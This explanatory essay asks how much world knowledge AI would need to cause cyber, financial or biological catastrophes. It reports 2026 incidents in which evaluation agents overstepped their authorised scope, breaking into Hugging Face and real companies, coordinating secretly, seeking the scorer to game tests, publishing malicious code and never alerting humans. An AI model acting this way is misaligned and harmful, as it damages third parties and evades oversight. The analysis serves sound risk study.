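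The attack that Google described a year later involved less human supervision, but a person still seems to have set its direction. The software, called exploit_agent, examined updates to other companies' programs, looked for weaknesses and attacked without asking anyone for approval. Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that the software's operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. NCSC likewise expects, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals. These cases, unlike the 2026 break-ins by laboratories' own agents during tests, provide little evidence of what a model would attack if nobody gave it a target.

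### From an intrusion to a catastrophe

As far as anyone has reported, none of these intrusions came close to causing 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Stealing documents rarely does damage on that scale, and even wrecking a large company's computers may not. In 2017, destructive software called NotPetya hit the shipping company Maersk, which had to replace tens of thousands of computers and servers. Fortune (2018) puts the cost at up to $300 million, less than a third of California's threshold. To reach the threshold, an attack generally has to spread to many victims, as NotPetya did, disable something many others depend on, or interfere with machinery that can kill people. An earlier attack called Stuxnet shows what interfering with machinery involves.

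NotPetya began in Ukraine in June 2017. Its makers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used, and it copied itself between computers and made their contents unusable. The British and American governments identified the makers as the Russian military. The Kremlin denied responsibility, DW reports. The White House described the attack as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, but the malware caused billions of dollars in damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas. Besides Maersk, the victims included the food company Mondelez and government computers in several countries, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

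The software contained almost no information about these victims. It could spread from one Windows computer to the next, and it did the same thing on a computer in a shipping terminal as on one in a biscuit factory. After releasing it, its makers didn't need to steer it or track its progress. The harm was self-spreading, and the connections between companies determined how far it went. Its makers would have needed a much better model of those connections to keep the damage inside Ukraine.

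Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, also copied itself from computer to computer. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected machines by that September, most of them in Iran. On nearly all of them it did little besides spread. It searched for the particular arrangement of industrial controllers and motors that ran the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. There it changed the speed of the centrifuges so that they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

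Stuxnet's makers needed a narrow but extremely accurate model. They had to know which equipment the target plant used, how it was arranged, which speeds would damage it and what the operators expected to see. They also got little feedback, because the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. The *New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the software on centrifuges of the same type, so the makers seem to have practised on a copy. Even the part of the model that concerned people was local, covering what a handful of operators would notice but not how Iran's government would respond.

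There is much less evidence about AI carrying out attacks like Stuxnet than about AI attacking office networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial plant. AISI cautions that the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test did not show whether it could sabotage machinery. GPT-5.5 also failed, and at that time no model had succeeded. An AI might learn a great deal about a plant from documents on the company's network. But it would still have to predict how the equipment behaves under conditions the operators have always avoided, and it might get only one attempt.

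### Which cyber catastrophes need breadth

A destructive attack that spreads by itself through ordinary computers requires the least knowledge. The attacker needs a weakness that many organisations share, a way to spread and a place to start. Finding shared weaknesses requires detailed knowledge of software, and exploit_agent shows that attackers are already automating the search. The attacker doesn't need a model of society or of any particular victim, so an AI that knew only about computers could cause a catastrophe by the California measure.

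Deadly sabotage of a plant requires a detailed understanding of its machinery, its safety systems and the people who operate it, but almost no other knowledge.

An attacker needs broad knowledge of the world when it wants a particular effect on society. Whether an attack forces a government to make a concession depends on what its ministers will tolerate and whom they will blame. Whether a country stays without electricity for months depends on engineers, spare parts, neighbouring countries and the order in which the authorities restore supplies. The attacker can learn little of this from computers on the network.

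NotPetya gives some support to the objection that a really large attack can't be left to luck because someone must choose targets well, though the objection also holds that someone must foresee how the victims will recover. NotPetya's makers chose a good starting point, for which they had to know which accounting program Ukrainian businesses used, and Axios cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80 per cent of the damage occurred in Ukraine. But anyone could look up that one fact, and the losses at Maersk and Mondelez followed without any choice of target. Stuxnet's makers chose their target much more carefully, and this limited the damage, because software that damages only one arrangement of machines is harmless almost everywhere it spreads.

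The point about recovery is stronger. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in 2018 that the company had reinstalled its whole system in ten days while staff handled much of the shipping by hand. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Natanz replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, and the plant kept enriching uranium. In both cases, people the attackers had not modeled repaired the damage. Neither attack caused anything like a lasting collapse, and an attacker who intended one would have to predict and prevent such repairs.

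An attack could still prevent recovery without anyone having planned it. Maersk could buy tens of thousands of new computers because the manufacturers and delivery companies were still working. If NotPetya had disabled enough of those companies at once, the repairs would have taken far longer, whatever its makers knew about supply chains. Maersk also needed the records that control access to its network, and NotPetya had destroyed nearly every copy. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that one copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the local office before NotPetya could reach it.

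## Can an AI do harm while mistaken about its own situation?

People chose the targets of Stuxnet and of the 2025 espionage campaign, and knew what they wanted from them. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into real organisations during security tests, though nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations. The agents understood computers well enough to get in, but they were wrong about basic facts of their own situation, such as how OpenAI would mark their test or whether the company they were attacking was real. Such agents write out their reasoning as they work, so "believed" here means that an agent stated a claim in its reasoning and acted in line with it.

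### The break-in at Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which proves that the attack worked. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness could never lead to the flag. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

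On 8 July, OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but that evening an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could see it. Others replied, and the agents began using that location as a shared message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no model had solved.

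OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records, two from METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

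### A check that did not exist

Within an hour of the first message, one agent proposed that any agent could cheat by calculating its flag from public information about ExploitGym. Within four hours, an agent that had solved its own task without cheating confirmed that the calculated flag matched the real one, as one of the investigators explains in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. Any agent could then have submitted a calculated flag and passed.

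The agents held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym. In the published test, a flag is not enough, because the scorer also checks whether the agent obtained it through the intended weakness. Wijk and colleagues learned that OpenAI's own version did not include this check. The paper was accurate and the agents' conclusion was reasonable, but that conclusion was wrong about the test they were taking.

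Feedback could not easily correct the error, because submitting a flag ended an agent's run and the agent never learned the verdict. Each agent had to submit based on a prediction about the scorer. Some agents used their submissions to gather information about the scorer for the others, but this did not settle the question.

The agents also lost very little by waiting. If an agent thinks its calculated flag has a 90 per cent chance of passing, and it still has days of computing time left, it loses nothing by first looking for a better answer. The burden of the search falls on whoever owns the computers it searches. According to Cotra, however, one agent near the end of its run declined to test a new trick for the others because the calculated flag was probably good enough, and it put the risk of spoiling its own submission at more than 10 per cent.

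The agents corrected a different mistake much faster. The agent that coordinated much of the work on the board hoped that Hugging Face's servers also ran the programs that the agents had to attack in their tests. It asked others to look for a connection. They found none, and it seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face. Looking took little effort and did not end anyone's run, so feedback worked as it does in most computer tasks.

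### What the agents wanted and what they got

Wijk and colleagues had AI tools label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives, and most of the agents wanted to know how the scorer worked.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
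| Shared computers or login credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

Hugging Face's engineers, who reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, concluded instead that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues were better placed to judge motives because they could read the agents' reasoning, while the engineers worked from outside OpenAI. But Wijk and colleagues' labels are also uncertain. They did not have time to check them carefully, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. The disagreement does not affect the central point, because an agent that could already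 calculate its flag needed neither the solution nor the scorer's code.

OpenAI says that the attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the leading agents stopped running before they could submit anything, and those that searched Hugging Face found little about the scorer.

The damage to Hugging Face was still real. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, obtained login credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to the police. It also advised users to replace their access tokens.

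If the agents had known how OpenAI would score them, many would probably have submitted their calculated flags on 9 July, about two days before the first break-in at Hugging Face. A more accurate belief might therefore have prevented the attack. But it might not have stopped every agent, since 66 of the 100 also showed interest in gaining access to computers in general, and agents from the same research model had already broken into one of OpenAI's own systems in June.

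### What the agents had right

Although the agents were confused about some things, they understood the software they attacked well enough to find weaknesses its makers had missed, and they knew that the attack was not part of their task. Wijk and colleagues published the agents' reasoning in August, and it contradicts Fortune's (2026) July report that the models may not have considered their work to be cheating. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task.

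This knowledge rarely changed what the agents did. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope but that its task was impossible and the others were doing it, so it should continue. A few refused. One agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

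The agents had a fairly good model of what people would permit. But a world model doesn't determine how much weight an agent gives to the results it predicts. A more accurate model of human rules would have done little to protect Hugging Face, because the agents already knew the rules and attacked anyway.

### Real companies in a simulated exercise

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, a Claude model broke into the real systems of one of three organisations. Each run set a fictional scenario in which the model had to find a flag on another machine. Anthropic's instructions said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the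 company that ran the tests with it.

The models therefore took the real systems they reached to be part of the exercise. Security tests often contain realistic details, so a convincing target is poor evidence that the target is real. The models' assumption is also correct more than 99.99 per cent of the time, since a model broke into a real organisation in only six of the runs that Anthropic reviewed. An agent that acts on the assumption without checking can still cause harm in the remaining cases.

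In four of the runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and attacked it instead. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real business data. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped the attack for that reason. In two of the runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

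Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, because it expected the computers of the fictional company in its exercise to install the package. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The date was correct, but it probably looked false because a model's training data end before its release. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials it obtained there to go further into that company's systems. The model had not known the company existed when it published the package, and it mistook the scanners for scripted parts of the exercise.

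In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine belonged to an account with no connection to the exercise, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

None of these errors made the attacks less effective, because a weak password opens a real server just as it opens a simulated one. In reinforcement learning terms, the models predicted the next state well enough but were wrong about what that state meant outside the computer. An AI with this kind of world model can break into a server, but the world model is no help in deciding whether to do so.

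Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That explanation best fits the sixth run, where correcting the false belief ended the attack, and fits the four Opus runs less well, because the model continued after learning the truth. Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

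### Harm as an aim and harm as a by-product

Harm is the aim of a plan if the plan succeeds only when the harm occurs, as with Stuxnet. If Stuxnet's makers had been wrong about which speeds would break the centrifuges, the attack would have failed and Natanz would have been safer. Harm is a by-product if an agent causes it while pursuing something else and has no use for it. The agents at Hugging Face wanted information, and they gained nothing from the repair work the company had to do.

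How much an agent's errors protect the victim depends on when in its plan the harm happens. The earlier 20-step plan, with a 90 per cent chance of success at each step and no retries, succeeds 12 per cent of the time. If the harm comes from the last step, it also happens 12 per cent of the time. If it comes from the fifth step, when the agent breaks into another company's servers, it happens 59 per cent of the time, and in about four out of five of those cases the plan later fails.

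Now suppose that the last step is impossible because the agent has misunderstood its situation. An agent that aims to cause harm at the last step will then never cause it, but an agent that causes harm at the fifth step will still do so 59 per cent of the time. The agents at Hugging Face were like the second agent, since nothing they could have found there would have improved on the flags they could already calculate.

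By-product harm still requires some accurate knowledge, because every step up to the harmful one has to work. An agent that could not get into the servers would have done no damage, however confused it was about the scorer. How much the agent must know depends on the harmful step, not on its goal, which can be impossible to achieve.

OpenAI calls the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". The agents chose to attack Hugging Face and often knew that they shouldn't, so a critic could object that "byproduct" makes a deliberate break-in sound like an accident. The word doesn't excuse the attack. It matters here because the damage would remain even if the agents were wrong about what the attack would gain them, just as a window broken by a burglar stays broken if the painting he stole turns out to be a copy.

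### How far the damage went

Neither company's case came close to a catastrophe by the California measure, although Mother Jones reports that Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody reported a death, and the known losses were data, credentials and the work of repairing systems. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered the public models and datasets on its site, and it confirmed that its published software was clean. Changes to any of these could have spread the harm to developers who rely on them.

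People and automated systems also noticed some of the attacks. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. One agent mistook its loss of access for an overloaded server and decided to wait, apparently without considering that people had discovered the attack. PyPI's security systems removed Claude's package automatically. But OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the end of that month had not noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

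Both companies had run the tests without their product safeguards. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is OpenAI's own measurement on a single test, but it suggests that the July figures are a poor guide to how often a public chatbot would do the same.

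The agents' goals limited the damage too. An agent looking for information has a reason to keep the servers running, and a Hugging Face engineer told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent had a key that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to use the key because of the ethical risk, but continued the intrusion in other ways. An equally skilled agent whose goal required shutting the servers down could have done so.

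Part of the explanation is chance. In the early hours of 12 July, a day before Hugging Face locked the others out, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended these agents' runs, but they do not know what it was.

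## Could systems that model only their own market cause a financial crisis?

Trading programs can do damage just by buying and selling as their owners intended. A typical program predicts the next price from recent prices and orders, and receives the result of each trade within a fraction of a second. Its model can be accurate even if it leaves out the other programs that react to the same prices in the same way.

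### How similar programs move a price together

Suppose a program sells whenever the price of a share falls, and its sales push the price down by a further twentieth of that fall. One such program would turn a 1 per cent fall into a fall of about 1.05 per cent. Ten identical programs would together add half a per cent, then react to that fall and add a quarter, and so on until the price had fallen 2 per cent. Nineteen would turn the same 1 per cent into 20 per cent. With twenty or more, each round of selling lowers the price at least as much as the one before, and the price keeps falling until someone with a different rule starts buying or the exchange stops trading.

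Each program predicts the effect of its own trades equally well in all these cases. Its model lacks only the number of other programs, which it cannot infer from the price. Such a market also fails one of the conditions for relying on feedback, because it changes in response to the programs learning from it. Usually a falling price attracts buyers who think the share is now cheap, and their buying limits the fall. A crash happens when those buyers are absent or too slow.

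### The Flash Crash of 2010

American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour on 6 May 2010. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated jointly. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reproduces the central part of the official account.

Prices were already unusually volatile that afternoon, and there were fewer offers to buy than usual. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it already owned. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale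 took.

This rule contains a tiny model of the market, in which heavy trading means many buyers. The model is usually right. That afternoon, however, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells about 900 in the next. If the same contracts each change hands twice, the volume doubles and the program sells about 1,800, although no new buyer has arrived.

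Meanwhile, other firms bought the cheap E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. By 2:45 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

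Some individual shares kept falling, partly because many small investors had standing orders to sell if the price fell far enough. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. According to the SEC, many were at prices of a penny or less, or as high as $100,000. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal, and the main indices closed about 3 per cent down on the day.

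Kirilenko and colleagues analysed every E-mini trade during regular hours on that day and the three days before it. They found that the fastest traders responded to price changes during the crash just as they had on the earlier days, so the crash did not depend on their programs malfunctioning. The traders who normally buy from sellers and resell to buyers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 the fund wanted to sell.

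The cause is still disputed. The data company Nanex argues that the fund's program never sent orders that forced an immediate sale, while the economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders did. In 2015, US prosecutors accused a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year. On any of these accounts, nobody involved needed to model more than a few closely linked markets.

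### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because one of its programs did not use feedback that the company already had (SEC, *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, 2013).

The program was a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested Power Peg again. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on, but a technician forgot to install it on one of the eight servers.

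When 212 customer orders reached that server on 1 August, it ran Power Peg and sent orders without counting the shares already filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this to the router. In 45 minutes Knight traded 397 million shares, an average of nearly 1.9 million for each customer order. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

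Knight's staff also misunderstood the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on the emails. During the malfunction, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well. Knight had no automatic limit to stop trading when its losses or holdings grew too large.

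The damage stayed largely within Knight, and other firms did not fail with it. Knight merged with another trading company the next year and paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013). A single faulty program caused losses nearly half as large as California's billion-dollar threshold in less than an hour.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The programs of 2010 and 2012 followed fixed rules. Programs that learn from experience could become similar in ways that nobody intended. For example, economists have studied in detail whether such programs would learn to charge high prices together, as a cartel does, without communicating.

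Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an entry for each combination of a situation and an action, which estimates the future profit from that action. After each round it updates the entry it has just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the next situation)

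Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight given to future profits. If the old entry is 100, the latest experience is worth 80 and α is 0.1, the new entry is 98. The table is barely a world model, because it records how profitable a price has been and contains no separate prediction of what a rival will do next.

In the main experiment, two such programs started with no information about the market and repeatedly set prices for competing products, in 1,000 separate sessions. They typically settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Groups of three or four programs still colluded substantially, though less than pairs did.

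The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price a minute, 500,000 rounds would take almost a year, and a real market would change in that time. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a newer kind of learning program that could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about five weeks at the same pace. However, only 36 per cent of his simulations produced programs that had learned to punish a one-round price cut enough to make it unprofitable.

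Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, applied the idea to financial markets. In their simulation, several Q-learning programs are given an asset's true value and trade with others who don't have this information. A program that buys aggressively drives the price towards the true value, which reduces profits for all the programs, so they earn more as a group if they all trade cautiously. Each program's record of the past covers only the previous round's price and asset value.

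The programs learned to trade cautiously in two ways. When there was little random trading and prices did not track value closely, they learned a punishment strategy, in which they all traded aggressively for a time if the price strayed far from its usual level. When random trading was heavy or prices tracked value closely, they became cautious through a mistake that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". An aggressive strategy has more variable results, so bad luck sometimes makes it look worse than it is. The program then stops using the strategy and never gets the results that would correct its estimate. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps using the strategy until its results average out.

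All the trading programs used the same algorithm with the same settings, which the paper describes as helpful for collusion but not necessary. It also presents its results as a proof of concept. Even less foresight could be enough for collusion. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) found that programs that optimize only for immediate profit can drift into cooperation because their trial and error becomes statistically linked.

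Such results may be fragile. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that some earlier findings disappeared when researchers added noise, and that more exploration would plausibly make collusion less stable. The second route in the trading experiment partly answers this concern because it becomes stronger with more noise. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" when there is no agreement or intent. That objection matters to a court deciding whether anyone broke the law, but for financial stability it matters more that the simulated markets became less liquid, so a sale of a given size moved the price further. The programs did not cause a crash in these experiments, but less liquid markets crash more easily.

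### Traders that run on the same language model

Traders built on language models can read news and company reports as well as prices, so they could have much broader world models than the programs above. Even so, traders running the same language model may share errors. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can produce sensible prices even from naive traders, but only if the traders' errors are independent.

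Suppose each of 100 traders has a 10 per cent chance of misreading an announcement and selling. If their errors are independent, about ten sell, and the chance that thirty or more do is negligible. If all 100 use the same model and respond identically, there is a 10 per cent chance that they all sell by mistake; otherwise none do. Both groups average ten mistaken sales, but only the second can start a crash.

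Early experiments with language-model traders give mixed evidence. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira gave language models different trading styles in a simulated stock market. The models followed their instructions consistently, and the market produced both bubbles and reasonable prices. He warned that similar responses from many such traders could affect stability. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve used language models to repeat a classic laboratory test of herding. The models followed the crowd less than human participants had and relied mostly on their private information, but instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd.

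The second result is reassuring about the danger of traders copying each other. It is less informative about traders who receive the same information and process it with the same model without ever looking at each other.

In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, listed correlated markets and dependence on outside suppliers among the vulnerabilities from AI. Its October 2025 report (FSB 2025) repeats the list and examines how much financial institutions rely on a few critical suppliers and how hard those suppliers would be to replace. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models could take increasingly correlated positions and amplify shocks.

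Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) summarises twelve sound practices that the FSB proposed in June 2026 for institutions that adopt AI. They cover how an institution governs its AI and manages it from development to use. These practices could well prevent another failure like Knight's, but they are a weaker defence against correlated selling, because a bank can test its own model thoroughly and still not know how many competitors bought the same one.

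### What would have to fail

A crash is a steep fall in prices. It becomes a crisis when banks and funds cannot pay what they owe, lenders stop lending, and businesses and households elsewhere suffer. Neither the Flash Crash nor Knight's loss became a crisis.

Trading halts are the first safeguard. Since 2010, US regulators have added limits on how far individual shares can move within a few minutes. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 also stops share trading across the country for 15 minutes, which happened on four days in March 2020. But large parts of the bond and currency markets have no equivalent, because dealers trade directly with each other. A halt also works only if some traders act differently when it ends. The five-second pause in 2010 worked because buyers came back. If most potential buyers ran the same model and had seen nothing new during the pause, they would presumably make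 the same decision again.

Borrowing determines whether falling prices bankrupt anyone. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares, having borrowed $90 million to buy them. After a 5 per cent fall, its shares are worth $95 million and its own stake has halved to $5 million. To restore its original ten-to-one ratio of shares to its own money, it has to sell $45 million of shares, which pushes prices down further. This is the same loop as among the trading programs, except that the fund's lenders may force it to sell. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies, raising concerns about borrowing in bond and share markets at a time of high valuations and market concentration (FSB, 2026).

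Britain came close to such a crisis in September 2022, when a government plan for tax cuts drove down the price of its bonds. Pension funds had borrowed against these bonds, and their lenders demanded more security. Each fund's strategy made sense for a fund acting alone, but when the funds sold bonds to raise the money, their combined sales lowered the price again and led to further demands. The spiral stopped when the Bank of England offered to buy bonds five days after the announcement. It spent £19.3 billion.

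Central banks are well placed to stop a crash caused only by trading programs, because the assets are still worth roughly what they were before. They can lend, or buy the assets, until prices recover. They had much more difficulty in 2008, when many American borrowers could not repay their mortgages and the losses were real. A crash caused by trading programs would be harder to contain if it exposed losses that already existed or moved faster than officials could. The Flash Crash took minutes, and even a quick response from a central bank can take five days.

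Damage to the financial system's computers would be harder to repair with money, since a central bank can lend to a bank that has lost its records but can't restore the records. Bailey's letter was mainly about this danger. He warned that frontier AI increases cyber risk and asked financial institutions to make sure they and their critical suppliers could recover. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes him as writing that the risks "will not respect national borders". An intrusion that disabled a payment system during a crash would be much more dangerous than either event alone, and it could happen even if the intruder didn't know about the crash.

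Trading systems with local models could start a crisis by accident if people had already borrowed too much and the safeguards failed. The systems would not need to model the debt or the safeguards.

### Causing a crisis on purpose

An attacker who wanted to cause a crisis could not leave those conditions to chance and would have to know which firms were close to failing and who would fail with them. Even people inside the financial system often lack this information. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in March 2021, its banks lost more than $10 billion in total. Each bank knew how much it had lent to Archegos but not how much the others had. The losses were ten times California's threshold, but no general crisis followed.

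An attacker would also have to predict what the authorities would do, including whether they would halt trading, cancel trades or rescue a bank. George Soros's fund bet on such a prediction in 1992, when it sold about $10 billion worth of pounds. It expected the British government to stop defending the pound's exchange rate, because the high interest rates this required were hurting an economy in recession. The government did so on 16 September. The fund wanted only to make a profit, but its bet still depended on a model of British politics and German interest rates.

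Trial and error would help an attacker less in financial markets than in a computer network. Prices respond at once, but exchanges record which account made each trade, and regulators change the rules after an incident, as they did after the Flash Crash. Failed attempts are also expensive, as Knight's losses from 45 minutes of unintended trading show, although an attacker who had broken into a broker's systems could make the broker pay.

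A trading system might also worsen a crisis without anyone intending it. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee suggested in 2025 that an AI model might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. The model could do this without any concept of a bank failure, having learned only that its profits rise when markets fall sharply and which of its own trades help cause those falls.

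## Does a biological catastrophe require a model of society?

Someone who released a contagious disease would not have to predict how society would react, as an attacker trying to cause a financial crisis would with banks and governments, because infected people pass a disease on whether or not anyone has foreseen what they will do. The hard part is making the pathogen, which takes deep knowledge of one field, practical laboratory skill and many slow experiments.

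### How a disease spreads without steering

Like NotPetya, a contagious disease causes harm that keeps growing after release without further steering. It spreads through contact between people rather than connections between computers.

The speed of spread depends on R, the average number of people each case infects. If R is 3, one case leads to 3 new cases in the first generation, 9 in the second and 27 in the third. Generation *n* has Rⁿ new cases.

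| | Each case infects 1.5 others | Each case infects 3 others |
|---|---|---|
| New cases in the fifth generation | about 8 | 243 |
| New cases in the tenth generation | about 58 | about 59,000 |
| All cases up to the tenth generation | about 171 | about 89,000 |
| Generations until 5,000 people have caught it | 19 | 8 |

The second disease is twice as infectious as the first, but it causes about a thousand times as many new cases in the tenth generation. If either disease killed 1% of the people who caught it, 5,000 cases would mean 50 deaths, roughly California's threshold for a catastrophe. At five days per generation, the first disease would reach 5,000 cases in about three months and the second in about six weeks.

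The formula works only early in an outbreak, while almost everyone can still catch the disease and nobody has changed their behaviour. An outbreak that begins with a single case can also die out by chance. In the simplest model, in which infections happen independently, the chance of this is about 42 per cent if R is 1.5 and 6 per cent if R is 3.

R depends on society, for example on how crowded people's homes are, but whoever releases a pathogen doesn't need to know R for the pathogen to spread. A pathogen that escaped from a laboratory by accident would spread in the same way.

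Chemical weapons and many biological weapons do not spread from person to person. They harm only the people they reach directly, so an attacker has to plan how to reach them. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, therefore treats making a pathogen and planning an attack as separate abilities. Planning requires some knowledge of people, but mostly of the people in one place.

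### Why making a pathogen is slow

A command on a computer network returns a result within a second, while an experiment with living material can take days and use up expensive supplies. When an experiment fails, it is often unclear which step went wrong.

If a skilled worker got each step of a ten-step procedure right 90 per cent of the time, and could check each step and repeat only the ones that failed, she would need about 11 steps on average to finish. If she could check only the final result, she would have to repeat the whole procedure until it worked, which would take about 29 steps on average. A novice who got each step right 70 per cent of the time would need about 14 steps with checks and about 350 without them, which is almost a year at one step a day.

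The novice lacks a good model of a small part of the world, namely how certain living materials and equipment behave. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by watching and doing and find it hard to write down. An AI system trained mostly on text may know a field's publications thoroughly and still be unable to tell a novice what she is doing wrong with her hands.

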